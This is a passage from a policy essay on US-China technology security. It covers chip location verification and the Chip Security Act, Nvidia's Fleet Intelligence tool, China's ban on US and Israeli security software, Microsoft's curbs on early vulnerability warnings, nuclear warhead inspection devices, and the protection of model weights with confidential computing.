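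So a fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, but a slow one proves very little. If a chip sold for use in Malaysia has been smuggled to Shenzhen, the check can't locate it and can only fail to confirm that it is in Malaysia. An honest customer's chip can fail the same check if the connection is bad or the data centre is cut off from the internet for security. After a failure, someone has to visit the building, or the government has to decide what to do about the chip.

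The method also assumes that the chip's key exists only inside that chip. If smugglers can extract the key, they can copy it to a cheap computer in Singapore that answers every challenge on time while the chip works in Shenzhen. Anyone who kept a copy of the key when the chip was made could do the same. Such keys also matter for protecting model weights, and a copied key could do much more damage there than it would by hiding a chip's location.

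Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet, and the chip will pass because it is in Malaysia. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, complained about this kind of remote access at a hearing on 3 December 2026 (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The month before, the Commerce Department had issued rules meant to stop it, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

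### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 Foster and Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives. It would require advanced chips to have "security mechanisms" that detect smuggling or misuse. The bill had made no progress when the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia, so the regulator was reacting to a proposal that could easily have failed.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026) quotes its main provisions in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill became law to require a mechanism for exported chips that could reliably show whether someone had diverted them. The department could choose software, firmware (the built-in code that runs a device), hardware or a physical method such as "periodic on-site audits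 or inventories" at the customer's data centre, and any one of these would be enough.

Under this version, the department might never require chips to send out a signal. It could instead send auditors to a Malaysian data centre to count the chips. That would not be a backdoor in the chip, though the data centre's owner might dislike having American auditors there.

Rehman thinks the committee's version is too weak. A customer that knows when auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment first, so Rehman wants inspections to be random or at very short notice, as with nuclear inspections. Rehman also objects that the deadlines are longer than in the original bill and suspects that the chip industry pressed for the extra time. Rehman admits to having no legal experience, but the point about notice is good, because the text provides only for periodic audits. Timed replies could help, since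 a server can check a chip every hour at almost no cost.

Industry groups opposed the bill, saying the technology wasn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Trade associations also wanted the technology validated at the scale of a global deployment before the law took effect. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, called this a Catch-22, because the industry was opposing the deployment that would provide the evidence. It said working prototypes already existed on H100 chips, and chips already sent out a great deal of telemetry about their temperature and power use.

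The campaigners are right that the timing method is simple and that nobody can test it worldwide without deploying it. But a prototype on a cooperative customer's chip doesn't show how well the method would withstand a smuggler with a chip in his workshop and months to work on it. The industry's objection would be stronger if it had focused on this gap in the testing.

Foster says Nvidia's staff didn't share the industry's doubts. He told MIT Technology Review that company representatives working with him on the technical questions told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). They never put it in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Foster isn't a neutral witness, but his account is believable. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund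 quotes Nvidia as saying software-based location verification was "technically feasible to develop", and the company had already built a tool that could do part of this.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. When lawmakers moved in July 2026 to add the act and two other chip measures to the defence bill, Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

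House and Senate leaders had agreed to the additions by early December and needed only Scott's approval. He gave it on 3 December, having never signalled support for the measures, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The additions also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines. On 4 December Faisal reported that Congress might release the defence bill that week. The Chip Security Act was therefore close to passing but not yet law.

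### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. It is a free service that lets customers see where their chips are, monitor their condition and use cryptography to check them for tampering. Nvidia has also made it open source, so customers can inspect the code themselves. A company official told Reuters at the time that the software would estimate a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia confirmed that the tool could indicate which country a chip was in, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling.

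Nvidia's GPU tracking tool was originally optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use it. According to *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026), the records feed into audits by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which also banned Kaspersky. The tool already covered more than 100,000 data centre chips, a small share of those Nvidia has sold.

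The announcement came just before Huang had to testify in Congress. Lawmakers were investigating how Nvidia's most advanced chips had reached China and what the company had sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based firm. On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that, regrettably, he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules.

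The requirement to install Fleet Intelligence could help catch smugglers, even though they won't install it on stolen chips. Suppose a cloud company in Malaysia has bought 10,000 chips and only 7,000 appear in its records. An auditor can ask to see the other 3,000. Nvidia says it will also keep visiting customers' sites after delivery. These checks are weakest against a company that reports all its chips honestly and then ships some to China, because the auditor will find out only after they have gone.

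Some customers may welcome the tool if it gets them more chips. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt it if that helped customers win approval. But he also told Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that he worried the new American export rules were "vilifying an entire region". These customers are in countries that the American government doesn't regard as rivals. A Chinese cloud company would object much more strongly to sending Nvidia its records, because they could end up with the Bureau of Industry and Security.

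### Whether a location check is a backdoor

The Chinese regulator treated tracking and remote shutdown as parts of a single backdoor problem, but tracking a chip, shutting it down remotely and reading its data are three different capabilities.

| Power | What Washington could gain from it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting a chip's location | The chip's rough position and a sign that it is running | Fleet Intelligence does this, and the Chip Security Act could require it |
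| Disabling a chip | The ability to stop work in a foreign data centre | Foster plans a bill that could do this, but there is no public evidence that the H20 allowed it |
| Reading a chip's data | Model weights and users' information | The Chip Security Act doesn't call for it, and there is no public evidence that the H20 allowed it |

A location check that a supplier announces isn't a backdoor under the usual definitions, because the customer knows about it. It also reveals fairly little, since the chip's reply contains a signature on a random number, which the chip can produce without opening any files. A secret location check would be more serious, especially for a military data centre whose existence was secret.

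Nvidia makes roughly this distinction. In his August 2025 blog post, Reber accepted software that a customer chooses to use, such as a service for finding a lost phone, but rejected controls in a chip that its owner can't remove. The distinction is sensible, but the new rule has weakened Nvidia's version of it. A cloud company that has to run Fleet Intelligence to keep buying chips isn't choosing freely, even if the tool is only software and its code is public.

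Supporters of the Chip Security Act describe it as an anti-smuggling measure. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs the bill, said that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" so that the government could tell which country it went to. Foster has said that the United States has the technical tools to keep powerful AI technology out of the wrong hands. On this view, customers who keep their chips where they promised have nothing to fear. This is a good answer to concerns about location reporting, but it doesn't address China's worry about remote shutdown.

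Foster has given China the best reason for that worry. He told MIT Technology Review that he would introduce a stricter bill in the new year, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate and someone would verify it before a chip could connect. Depending on how Congress wrote the law, this could work as a kill switch without anyone sending a shutdown command. If each licence lasted 90 days, for example, the American government could stop renewing licences for China in a crisis, and the chips there would stop working within three months. A criminal who stole the key used to sign the licences might also be able to hold data centres to ransom.

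Checking a chip's location and enforcing a licence would need much of the same technology. In both cases the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, contact a server and run code that its owner can't change. The two differ in what the chip does if the check fails. A supplier could change that with one firmware update, and a Chinese customer who had inspected the earlier version would have to repeat the inspection.

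Location checks add little to the separate risk that Nvidia could read its customers' data. Any Nvidia chip needs drivers and firmware from Nvidia, which the company updates regularly. If Washington could force Nvidia to steal a Chinese company's model weights, those updates would probably be a better way to do it than a location-checking tool that signs random numbers. Chinese buyers had just as much reason to fear this before anyone in Congress proposed tracking chips.

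China's complaint was therefore a weak accusation against the H20 but a better prediction of American policy. Within 16 months Nvidia had made location reporting compulsory for some foreign customers, and the congressman who helped to start the debate was planning a bill to make chips depend on a licence. If it passes, Nvidia could be legally required to include remote shutdown in chips it sells in future, but this wouldn't show that the H20 had a kill switch in 2025.

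## Security products and warnings withdrawn between the United States and China, 2025 to 2026

China was turning away other foreign suppliers besides Nvidia. In January 2026 Chinese authorities told companies to stop using security software from more than a dozen American and Israeli firms, out of concern about what a supplier might do to its customers. Six months earlier, Microsoft had cut back the early warnings about software flaws that it gives Chinese security companies, because it worried about what the recipients might do with them.

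### The January 2026 instruction

Reuters' *China tells tech firms to ditch US, Israeli cyber software* (2026) cites three people briefed on the instruction, who said the authorities were concerned that the software could collect confidential information and send it abroad. Lee (2026), in *China bans cybersecurity products from top US, Israeli firms*, reported that Bloomberg News had seen the directive. Organisations had to identify any of the products they used and replace them with Chinese ones by the end of June 2026.

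The list had 16 names, including Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet and the Israeli firm Check Point, which all sell firewalls to large organisations. It also included VMware, McAfee, Google's security subsidiary Mandiant, and CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of computers in 2024. Claroty was also listed, although its researchers had argued a year earlier that a Chinese patient monitor probably had no hidden backdoor.

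The authorities also accused the firms of having ties to intelligence agencies, but gave no evidence and didn't explain what the security problems were. In a separate notice about Palo Alto, dated 19 December 2025 and seen by Bloomberg, a securities regulator wrote that "recent work" had found security issues in the products of a company with "a US-Western intelligence background". No details of any flaw in Palo Alto's products became public.

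Reuters couldn't establish how many companies had received the instruction, and two Chinese regulators didn't respond to its questions. Orca Security's chief executive said nobody had notified his company, and that denying people defensive tools would be a step in the wrong direction. Check Point also said it had received no notice and would keep supporting its customers in China, mostly international companies, according to SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Firms React to China's Reported Software Ban*.

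CrowdStrike, SentinelOne, Recorded Future and Claroty said they didn't sell in China. The ban mattered more to Fortinet, which had three offices on the mainland, and to Palo Alto, which listed five offices in China, including one in Macau.

China's stated concern about data going abroad closely resembles the American reasoning on Kaspersky, and both governments acted without public proof of spying. But the Commerce Department let Kaspersky respond and published its reasons in the Final Determination. China published neither its instruction nor its evidence, so the suppliers had no specific claims to respond to.

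Other motives probably played a part. China's Xinchuang programme gives state-owned companies and government offices until 2027 to replace all their foreign software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing blocks Chinese entities from using U.S. and Israeli cybersecurity software*. Beijing may also have wanted to punish firms that embarrass it. Reuters noted that some listed companies had repeatedly accused China of hacking, which China denies. A wish to punish them would help explain why the list included firms with no Chinese customers, though a cautious official might have listed them anyway.

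China's software ban may have limited what one company told readers outside China. In February 2026, anonymous sources told Reuters that Palo Alto's executives had ordered its researchers to soften a report on a new hacking campaign, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The researchers were confident that the campaign was tied to China. The sources said the ban had made the executives worry that China would retaliate against the company's staff there or its clients elsewhere. The sources didn't provide the original wording, so outsiders can't judge how much the report changed.

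### After the June deadline

Neither the Chinese government nor the suppliers appear to have published figures on how many companies replaced their software in time. Palo Alto was still selling products in China five weeks after the deadline, when the internet regulator announced a formal review of them on 6 August. The regulator's Cybersecurity Review Office is conducting the review under China's national security and cybersecurity laws, according to China Daily's *US cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks faces review in China* (2026). Either the January instruction didn't cover all of Palo Alto's customers, therefore, or some of them didn't follow it.

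The announcement mentioned protecting critical infrastructure but no particular flaw or incident. Paganini (2026), in *Palo Alto Networks Faces China Cybersecurity Review Amid Rising Tech Tensions*, compared the case to the review of the memory maker Micron, which eventually withdrew its server products from China. Palo Alto said the review wasn't affecting its ability to serve customers. The regulator doesn't appear to have announced a result by early December, four months after the review began.

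### How Microsoft's early warnings work

Microsoft normally releases its security updates on one Tuesday each month. Attackers can compare the new code with the old to work out what Microsoft fixed, which puts people who don't install the update immediately at risk. Antivirus companies used to have to make the same comparison to write signatures against the attacks. Microsoft started the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) in 2008 to give these companies a head start, according to eWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Firm From Vulnerability-Sharing Group*.

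Members of the programme receive a technical description of each flaw before Microsoft releases the update, and sometimes proof-of-concept code that shows how to exploit it. An antivirus supplier that learns about a flaw on Monday can write a signature, test it against that code and send it out on Tuesday with Microsoft's update. If a factory can't restart its computers to install the update until Saturday, the signature can block attacks on them in the four days before then.

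In return, Microsoft requires members to sign a confidentiality agreement, not to sell tools for attacking networks, and to disclose any duty to report flaws to someone else. Members must also report to Microsoft after each month's updates, including data on how their signatures performed. Chinese members therefore send information about attacks to an American company and receive information that could be used to attack its customers.

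A dishonest member could do a lot of damage with a warning, which includes a description of the flaw and may include a program that exploits it, before anyone can install a fix. Microsoft had expelled a Chinese member in 2012. The security researcher Dustin Childs said that earlier leaks from the programme were associated with companies from China, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code* (2025).

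### The suspected SharePoint leak

In July 2025 hackers broke into the servers of as many as 400 organisations through flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents. They could steal a server's cryptographic keys and then install their own programs, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft restricts access to its cyber early warning systems*. Microsoft and others blamed at least some of the attacks on Beijing, which denied involvement.

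Microsoft told MAPP members about the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and first saw attempts to exploit them on 7 July, according to Satter's *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system*. The timing made several experts suspect a leak, and some thought the most likely explanation was that a rogue member had misused the information.

An earlier version of Microsoft's rules gave new members 24 hours' notice and more experienced ones five days. Microsoft released its July updates on 8 July, so those rules would fit the warnings of 7 July and 3 July. If they still applied, the newest members heard about the flaws on the day the attacks began and had very little time to pass anything on. A leaker would then more likely have been an established member, one of those Microsoft had most reason to trust.

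There may have been no leak, since hackers could have found the flaws themselves. They could also have stolen the warning from an honest member. Microsoft investigated whether there had been a leak but declined to discuss the investigation's status or name the companies it had restricted. No public evidence identifies any member, Chinese or otherwise, that leaked the information.

In July 2025, Microsoft began limiting what it shares with members of its early-warning program in "countries where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", as a spokesman put it in Bloomberg's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025). These members no longer receive proof-of-concept code. Under Microsoft's current rules, they get only general information, six hours before the updates are released. Other members get between 24 hours and five days' notice, and a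 few trusted ones help test the guidance.

Microsoft applied a jurisdiction test to companies but didn't expel those that failed. An undated member list on its website includes Alibaba, Baidu and the Chinese antivirus maker Antiy, along with Check Point and CrowdStrike, which China told its companies to avoid.

### Chinese rules on reporting flaws

The law behind Microsoft's decision took effect in September 2021, and American accounts of it differ. Atlantic Council's *Dragon Tails* (2022) describes it as requiring suppliers of network products to report flaws to China's industry ministry. Recorded Future's *China's Zero-Day Pipeline* describes a much broader law, under which every flaw must be reported to the ministry within two days, no matter who discovers it, and nobody may disclose one to foreigners. Recorded Future is one of the firms on China's list, so it isn't a neutral source.

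If the duty covers only a company's own products, Antiy doesn't have to report a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint. Even under the broader version, it could argue that it hadn't discovered the flaw, because Microsoft had told it through MAPP. The published accounts don't show that the law required any Chinese member to hand over Microsoft's warnings.

However, Chinese intelligence could get the information without that law. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) reported that 12 of the programme's 19 Chinese members were also listed as "technical support units", companies that help the state collect software flaws. The Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service, has access to flaws reported to the government. FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), from an American think tank that supports the limits,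 adds that Chinese firms also submit flaws voluntarily for financial benefit. This gives them a reason to pass on the flaws Microsoft shares with them.

There is some evidence that the ministry uses the flaws submitted to it for espionage. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, concluded that it does. Microsoft observed in the same year that Chinese hackers were using more zero-days, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists, and linked this to the new rules. The increase doesn't prove that the rules caused it, since the hackers may simply have improved. The American government also keeps some flaws secret for its own use, though Recorded Future says the American process generally favours disclosure.

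Microsoft's six-hour limit deals with this risk fairly well, and it doesn't require Microsoft to know which members are honest. If a Chinese member gets a warning five days early and reports it within two days, the ministry has at least three days to use the flaw before Microsoft releases a fix. With six hours' notice, a member that takes the full two days will report a flaw that Microsoft has already fixed. A member that wants to help Chinese spies can still call them immediately, but the spies will have only a few hours to use the flaw and no demonstration code.

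### Protection against ordinary criminals

Both withdrawals could change how well people are protected from criminals, though neither was aimed at them. The SharePoint attacks are the best evidence in favor of Microsoft's withdrawal. Attackers also used the flaws to deploy ransomware, so if a leak started the attacks, it helped criminals seeking money as well as any spies. Stopping such leaks would protect everyone who runs SharePoint, including Chinese companies. Childs called Microsoft's change positive, "if a bit late".

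Customers of Chinese antivirus companies are worse off, but those who install Microsoft's updates immediately lose very little, because they still get them at the same time as everyone else. Microsoft usually releases its updates at 10 in the morning in Seattle, so a warning sent six hours earlier reaches Beijing at about seven or eight in the evening. A Chinese supplier then has one evening to write a signature from a general description, with no demonstration to test it on. Customers who are slow to update, such as a factory that has to wait until Saturday, may be exposed for longer.

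China's ban could further delay protection against Windows flaws. If a bank in Shanghai replaces Check Point's software with a product from a Chinese member of Microsoft's early-notice program, it moves from a supplier that can qualify for at least 24 hours' notice of flaws in Microsoft's products to one that gets six. The switch may remove a possible route for foreign spies, but the bank's protection against a newly announced flaw could arrive later.

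A Chinese company that switches to a domestic supplier might still be better protected overall. China has more than 5,000 cybersecurity companies, according to SecurityWeek, and some may well stop more of the attacks that Chinese businesses face than a foreign supplier would. But moving a large company to a new firewall in less than six months is risky, since a mistake in the settings can leave the network open.

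Nobody appears to have published a count of break-ins before and after either change. Microsoft is best placed to measure the effect of its own limits, because members must tell it within 30 days which flaws they have covered. It could compare how quickly Chinese companies protected their customers before and after July 2025.

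## Nuclear warhead inspection equipment that both sides had to trust

The United States and China have mostly refused each other's security products or limited what they share. Nuclear powers that want to check the destruction of each other's warheads can't do that, because inspectors have to use equipment beside a weapon whose design is secret. Scientists in the United States, Russia, Britain and Norway have worked for decades on devices that neither side would have to trust without checking. No treaty has yet used one to confirm that a warhead is genuine, but this work is the closest precedent for rivals designing a security product together.

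### Two fears and two checks

Fuller notes in *Verification on the Road to Zero* that past treaties mostly limited missiles and bombers. A treaty on the warheads themselves would need a way to recognise fakes, since a country could hand over a dummy for destruction and keep the real warhead. The obvious way is to measure radiation, because plutonium and highly enriched uranium give off gamma rays in a pattern that depends on the material's type, mass and shape. A detector good enough to expose a fake would therefore also reveal much about the weapon's design.

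The country that owns the warhead, called the host, fears that the inspection device will record or transmit its secrets, while the inspector fears that the host has rigged the device to approve anything. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012), a paper from the American weapons laboratory Los Alamos, describes a separate check for each fear. Certification is the host's check that the device won't release anything sensitive, and authentication is the inspector's check that it reports accurately on the item being inspected.

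The inspector's check of the device and the host's check would each be fairly easy if it were the only one needed. But a side that examines the device in private could also tamper with it, so both sides want to be the last to examine it alone. If the inspector examines it on Monday and the host takes it apart on Tuesday to look for a hidden transmitter, the host could add a secret switch while it is open. The inspector would then want another private look on Wednesday, but could use it to add a transmitter, so the host would want the device back on Thursday.

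Hosts tend to win disputes over who controls the inspection equipment. Fuller describes a principle called host supply, under which the host is the last to hold in private any device that measures its warheads. The host may also insist that the device never leave the country afterwards, in case it still holds secrets. Fuller calls authentication the major unresolved issue.

### The detector that treaties did use

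In the late 1980s Sandia, another American weapons laboratory, designed a neutron detector for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspectors used it to tell banned missiles from permitted longer-range ones, according to Sandia Lab News. Under two later treaties, START and New START, inspectors used such detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear contained no nuclear material. No other radiation detector has been used under a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, according to *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020).

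The START rules, in the US State Department's *Procedures for the Use of Radiation Detection Equipment*, dealt with both sides' distrust of the equipment. Before the first inspection, the inspecting side provided one of almost every item of equipment for the host to buy or examine. The host could also partly take apart the sets that inspectors would use, but only in the inspectors' presence and without damaging anything. The sets then stayed in the host's country in the inspectors' tamper-proof containers, and the inspectors chose which set to use.

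To check a cruise missile, the host's escorts measured the background radiation twice, took the average and added four times its square root to set a limit. If the average was 100 counts, for example, the limit was 140. If the readings were within the limit at every point the inspectors chose, the missile needed no further inspection.

Hosts could accept this because a missile without a warhead can't reveal a warhead's design. Inspectors were less well protected. According to *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), inspectors under New START mostly checked that the detector responded to a known radioactive source, and did little or nothing to find out whether someone had changed the counter's software. New START expired in February 2026. No treaty has allowed a measurement to confirm that a warhead is present.

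### A Russian device that American scientists helped to design

Confirming a warhead would require an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret but shows inspectors only a yes or no. One of the best-documented examples is the AVNG, which grew out of a joint project of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to *AVNG* (Smith and MacArthur, 2019), the United States paid for the device, and VNIIEF, a Russian weapons institute in Sarov, built it.

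The AVNG checked whether a sealed container held plutonium, whether there was more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material. One detector recorded gamma rays, which identified the plutonium and its isotopes, and another counted neutrons to help work out the mass. Razinkov, Kondratov and colleagues explain in *The Design and Implementation of the AVNG Measurement System* that everything except the operator's panel was inside a shielded room, and that the panel had one red and one green lamp for each check.

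A green lamp is weak evidence, because a lamp wired to a battery would look the same. The AVNG therefore also had an open mode for unclassified samples, in which a screen showed the full measurements so that observers could compare them with the container's known contents. But a rigged device might display accurate results in open mode and false ones in secure mode.

The designers tried to prevent this by using two computers. The control computer had sensors that looked for grooves in the container, which marked its contents as unclassified, and it allowed the screen to be used only if it found them. The measurement computer did the same calculations either way. According to *AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, data could pass only from the measurement computer to the control computer, so the measurement computer got no signal from the control computer about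 which mode was on.

The Russians demonstrated the AVNG over three days in June 2009. The American observers weren't allowed into the secure area. In the morning they sat in a conference room with a telephone while the Russians took measurements, and in the afternoon they watched a video of the work. To check that the video was genuine, they telephoned requests such as "smile and wave at the camera". Each day they also handed over something unpredictable, such as an airline baggage tag, which had to appear in that day's video.

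*AVNG System Demonstration*, by Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, reports that the tests went well. A 3.5 kg sample of weapons-grade plutonium produced three green lights. The lights were also correct for two 1 kg samples, one weapons-grade and one not, and for a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. The operators then filled in a groove on one container so that the AVNG would treat its contents as secret, and the lights were again correct. When someone opened a door during a secure measurement, the system shut itself down.

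This showed that the AVNG worked, but gave much less evidence about whether Russia could have rigged it. Everyone already knew the contents of the only sample measured in secure mode, and the observers could not open the cabinets that week to confirm that the link was really one-way. Thron and colleagues wrote that authentication generally gives many layers of confidence, but never absolute confidence. Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, also conceded that joint measurements on known plutonium samples were not an ideal solution.

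The Americans' confidence came largely from years of joint design. The two sides had written the specifications together, met twice a year in the early stages and held monthly conference calls, so the observers recognised every component in the video. Luke concluded that adversaries can design such a system together, though it takes a great deal of work. The project took so long that many of its staff left before the end.

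Britain and Norway built a smaller information barrier, which checked only whether plutonium was weapons-grade. They tried it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, improved its calculations and tested it on standard samples in 2014, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). They also wrote two versions of its software, in different programming languages, to see which was easier to authenticate. Both governments stressed that it was a research tool and would be difficult to use in a real inspection.

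In a 2010 exercise, British hosts wouldn't tell Norwegian inspectors how they had built the warhead container, so the inspectors couldn't judge whether the hosts could fool a detector placed beside it. Even a fully trustworthy detector would not have solved this problem.

### Cheating only during the inspection

Tests on known samples can miss a device programmed to give false results at a particular time. Vavrek and colleagues wrote a program that checked the clock and, if an inspection was under way, copied a random 10% of the gamma rays detected, so that a weapon missing a tenth of its nuclear material would look complete. After ten such inspections, the host would have kept one weapon's worth of material. The program replaced functions in a software library, so an inspector who checked only the main analysis program would have found no changes.

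Vavrek and colleagues propose detecting tampering with inspection equipment by using a secret list of random settings, such as detector voltages and clock times. The inspector runs through the list before handing over the device and again after getting it back. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, someone has probably tampered with it. In their experiments with an ordinary gamma-ray detector, the method caught two kinds of tampering.

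The test is clever because it covers the hardware and software together. But it doesn't help if the host refuses to return a device that has measured a warhead, and a careful cheat could remove the program before returning the device.

### Random selection and dismantling

Random selection avoids the dispute over who examines the device last. The host certifies several identical copies, and the inspector randomly picks one to use on the warhead and others to take home. Those others have never been near a warhead, so the host can release them, and the inspector's engineers can dismantle them completely. Nobody needs to open the one used on the warhead.

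Suppose there are ten devices, the host has rigged one, and the inspector picks five at random to dismantle. The chance that the rigged device is among them is 5/10, or half. The inspector then uses one of the other five, so the host has only a one in ten chance of getting its rigged device into the inspection. Rigging more devices makes things worse for the host, assuming that the engineers recognise a rigged device when they dismantle it:

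| Devices rigged out of 10 | Chance of finding at least one among the 5 dismantled | Chance that the inspector uses a rigged device and finds none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 78% | 9% |
| 3 | 92% | 5% |
| 10 | 100% | 0% |

If the host rigs all ten copies of the equipment, competent engineers will find the change in any copy they dismantle, unless it is too subtle for them to notice. In that case, the host can rig every copy and random selection achieves nothing. The Crypto AG case showed that this is plausible.

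The copies also have to stay identical after the inspector has chosen. MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues warn in *Random Selection as a Confidence-Building Tool* that this is especially hard when the device is a large machine deep inside the host's country. If the host secretly alters it the night before the inspection, examining the unaltered copies in the inspector's laboratory will not reveal the change.

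Seals are the usual protection against tampering, but Vavrek and colleagues assume that a state could defeat most seals and locks without leaving a trace. Johnston and Warner (2020), who test security devices for weaknesses, say in *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* that they often find measures in nuclear safeguards that look secure but barely hinder a determined adversary.

### Old processors and loose components

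Taking a device apart to check it works best when the device has few components. According to Kütt and Glaser's *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), most information barriers have used fairly modern computers, and thirty years of research had not produced one that satisfied both the host and the inspector. Kütt and Glaser built theirs around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions.

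The age of the 6502's design matters as much as its simplicity. An engineer in the 1970s could hardly have planted a backdoor to cheat in a warhead inspection that nobody had yet imagined, with software that did not yet exist. Enthusiasts have also photographed the 6502 and worked out its entire circuit, so an inspector can compare a chip with that record.

In tests, the old computer clearly distinguished a stand-in for a genuine warhead from a stand-in for a fake. The first was radioactive cobalt, and the second was the same cobalt with a little caesium added. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, taking two or three minutes per measurement.

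A manufacturer still makes the 6502, so a host could cheat by passing off a new, altered chip as an old one. Kütt and Glaser suggest comparing chips with the known circuit under a high-resolution X-ray microscope, or finding a way to prove their age.

*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer prototype that has no processor. It is made from about 500 separate electrical parts, each roughly a centimetre across. The device fires neutrons at an object and counts those that pass through. Each isotope absorbs neutrons of certain energies, and lower-energy neutrons arrive later, so the number arriving at a given time shows how much of an isotope the object contains.

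The circuit counts neutrons only in time windows that the two sides have agreed on, and a row of small lights shows the total. The full signal, which could reveal secrets, passes through just 15 of its parts. The prototype could tell highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which represented a fake.

An inspector can X-ray or cut open every part on that circuit board, which is a big advance on searching a computer for hidden switches. But Kowitt and colleagues admit that someone could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping. They also haven't worked out how to authenticate the detector, the power supply or the cables.

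Polack and colleagues propose splitting a larger system into simple modules that pass data in one direction only. If the two sides supplied alternate modules, each would control what went into the other's modules and see what came out. A rigged module could still give a wrong answer, but the other side would have a chance to catch it.

### Why an AI chip is harder to check

Nvidia's H20 has millions of times as many transistors as the 6502. Kowitt and colleagues consider it impossible with current techniques to rule out hidden circuits among even millions of modern transistors. Older chips can't be used instead, because a processor from the 1970s is far too slow to run a modern AI model.

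The AVNG also had a much easier job. It showed three yes-or-no answers, and an inspector would notice if it showed anything else. A chip running an AI model produces answers for users all day, and a rigged one could hide stolen data among them. AI chips also need new firmware from time to time and, as with Huawei's equipment, checking one version doesn't show that the next is safe.

Random selection would also be less useful for AI chips. An arms inspector needs only one device that hasn't been tampered with, and can destroy five others to inspect them. A data centre uses all its chips, and a single rigged one might be enough to leak a model's weights. If a supplier had altered one chip in a shipment of 10,000, a customer who destroyed 100 at random to inspect them would have a 1% chance of finding it. If the supplier had built the weakness into the standard design, every chip would have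 it, but the customer's engineers would still have to recognise it.

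## Chip-based protection of model weights and the manufacturer's keys

Nobody can check an Nvidia chip the way arms inspectors check a simple circuit board, but AI developers can now use such chips to protect their model weights. Encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit between machines. But a chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and on an ordinary server anyone with administrator rights can copy them from memory.

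Confidential computing runs a program in a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner can't read. In its 2024 report on securing model weights, RAND called for hardware that could decrypt weights for processing without letting the decrypted weights out. RAND suggested that measures like this could take five years to put in place, according to SecurityWeek. Nvidia now sells chips that it says can protect weights this way.

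Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that secure enclaves let different parties run the chip, secure it and control the data. A developer can then use a data centre whose staff it doesn't trust, but it has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

### How an encrypted model starts running

Suppose an American developer wants to run its model on Nvidia's B200 chips in another company's data centre. It encrypts the weights, sends the files there and keeps the decryption key on its own server. In Nvidia's reference design, the model's owner controls this key and Nvidia never holds it.

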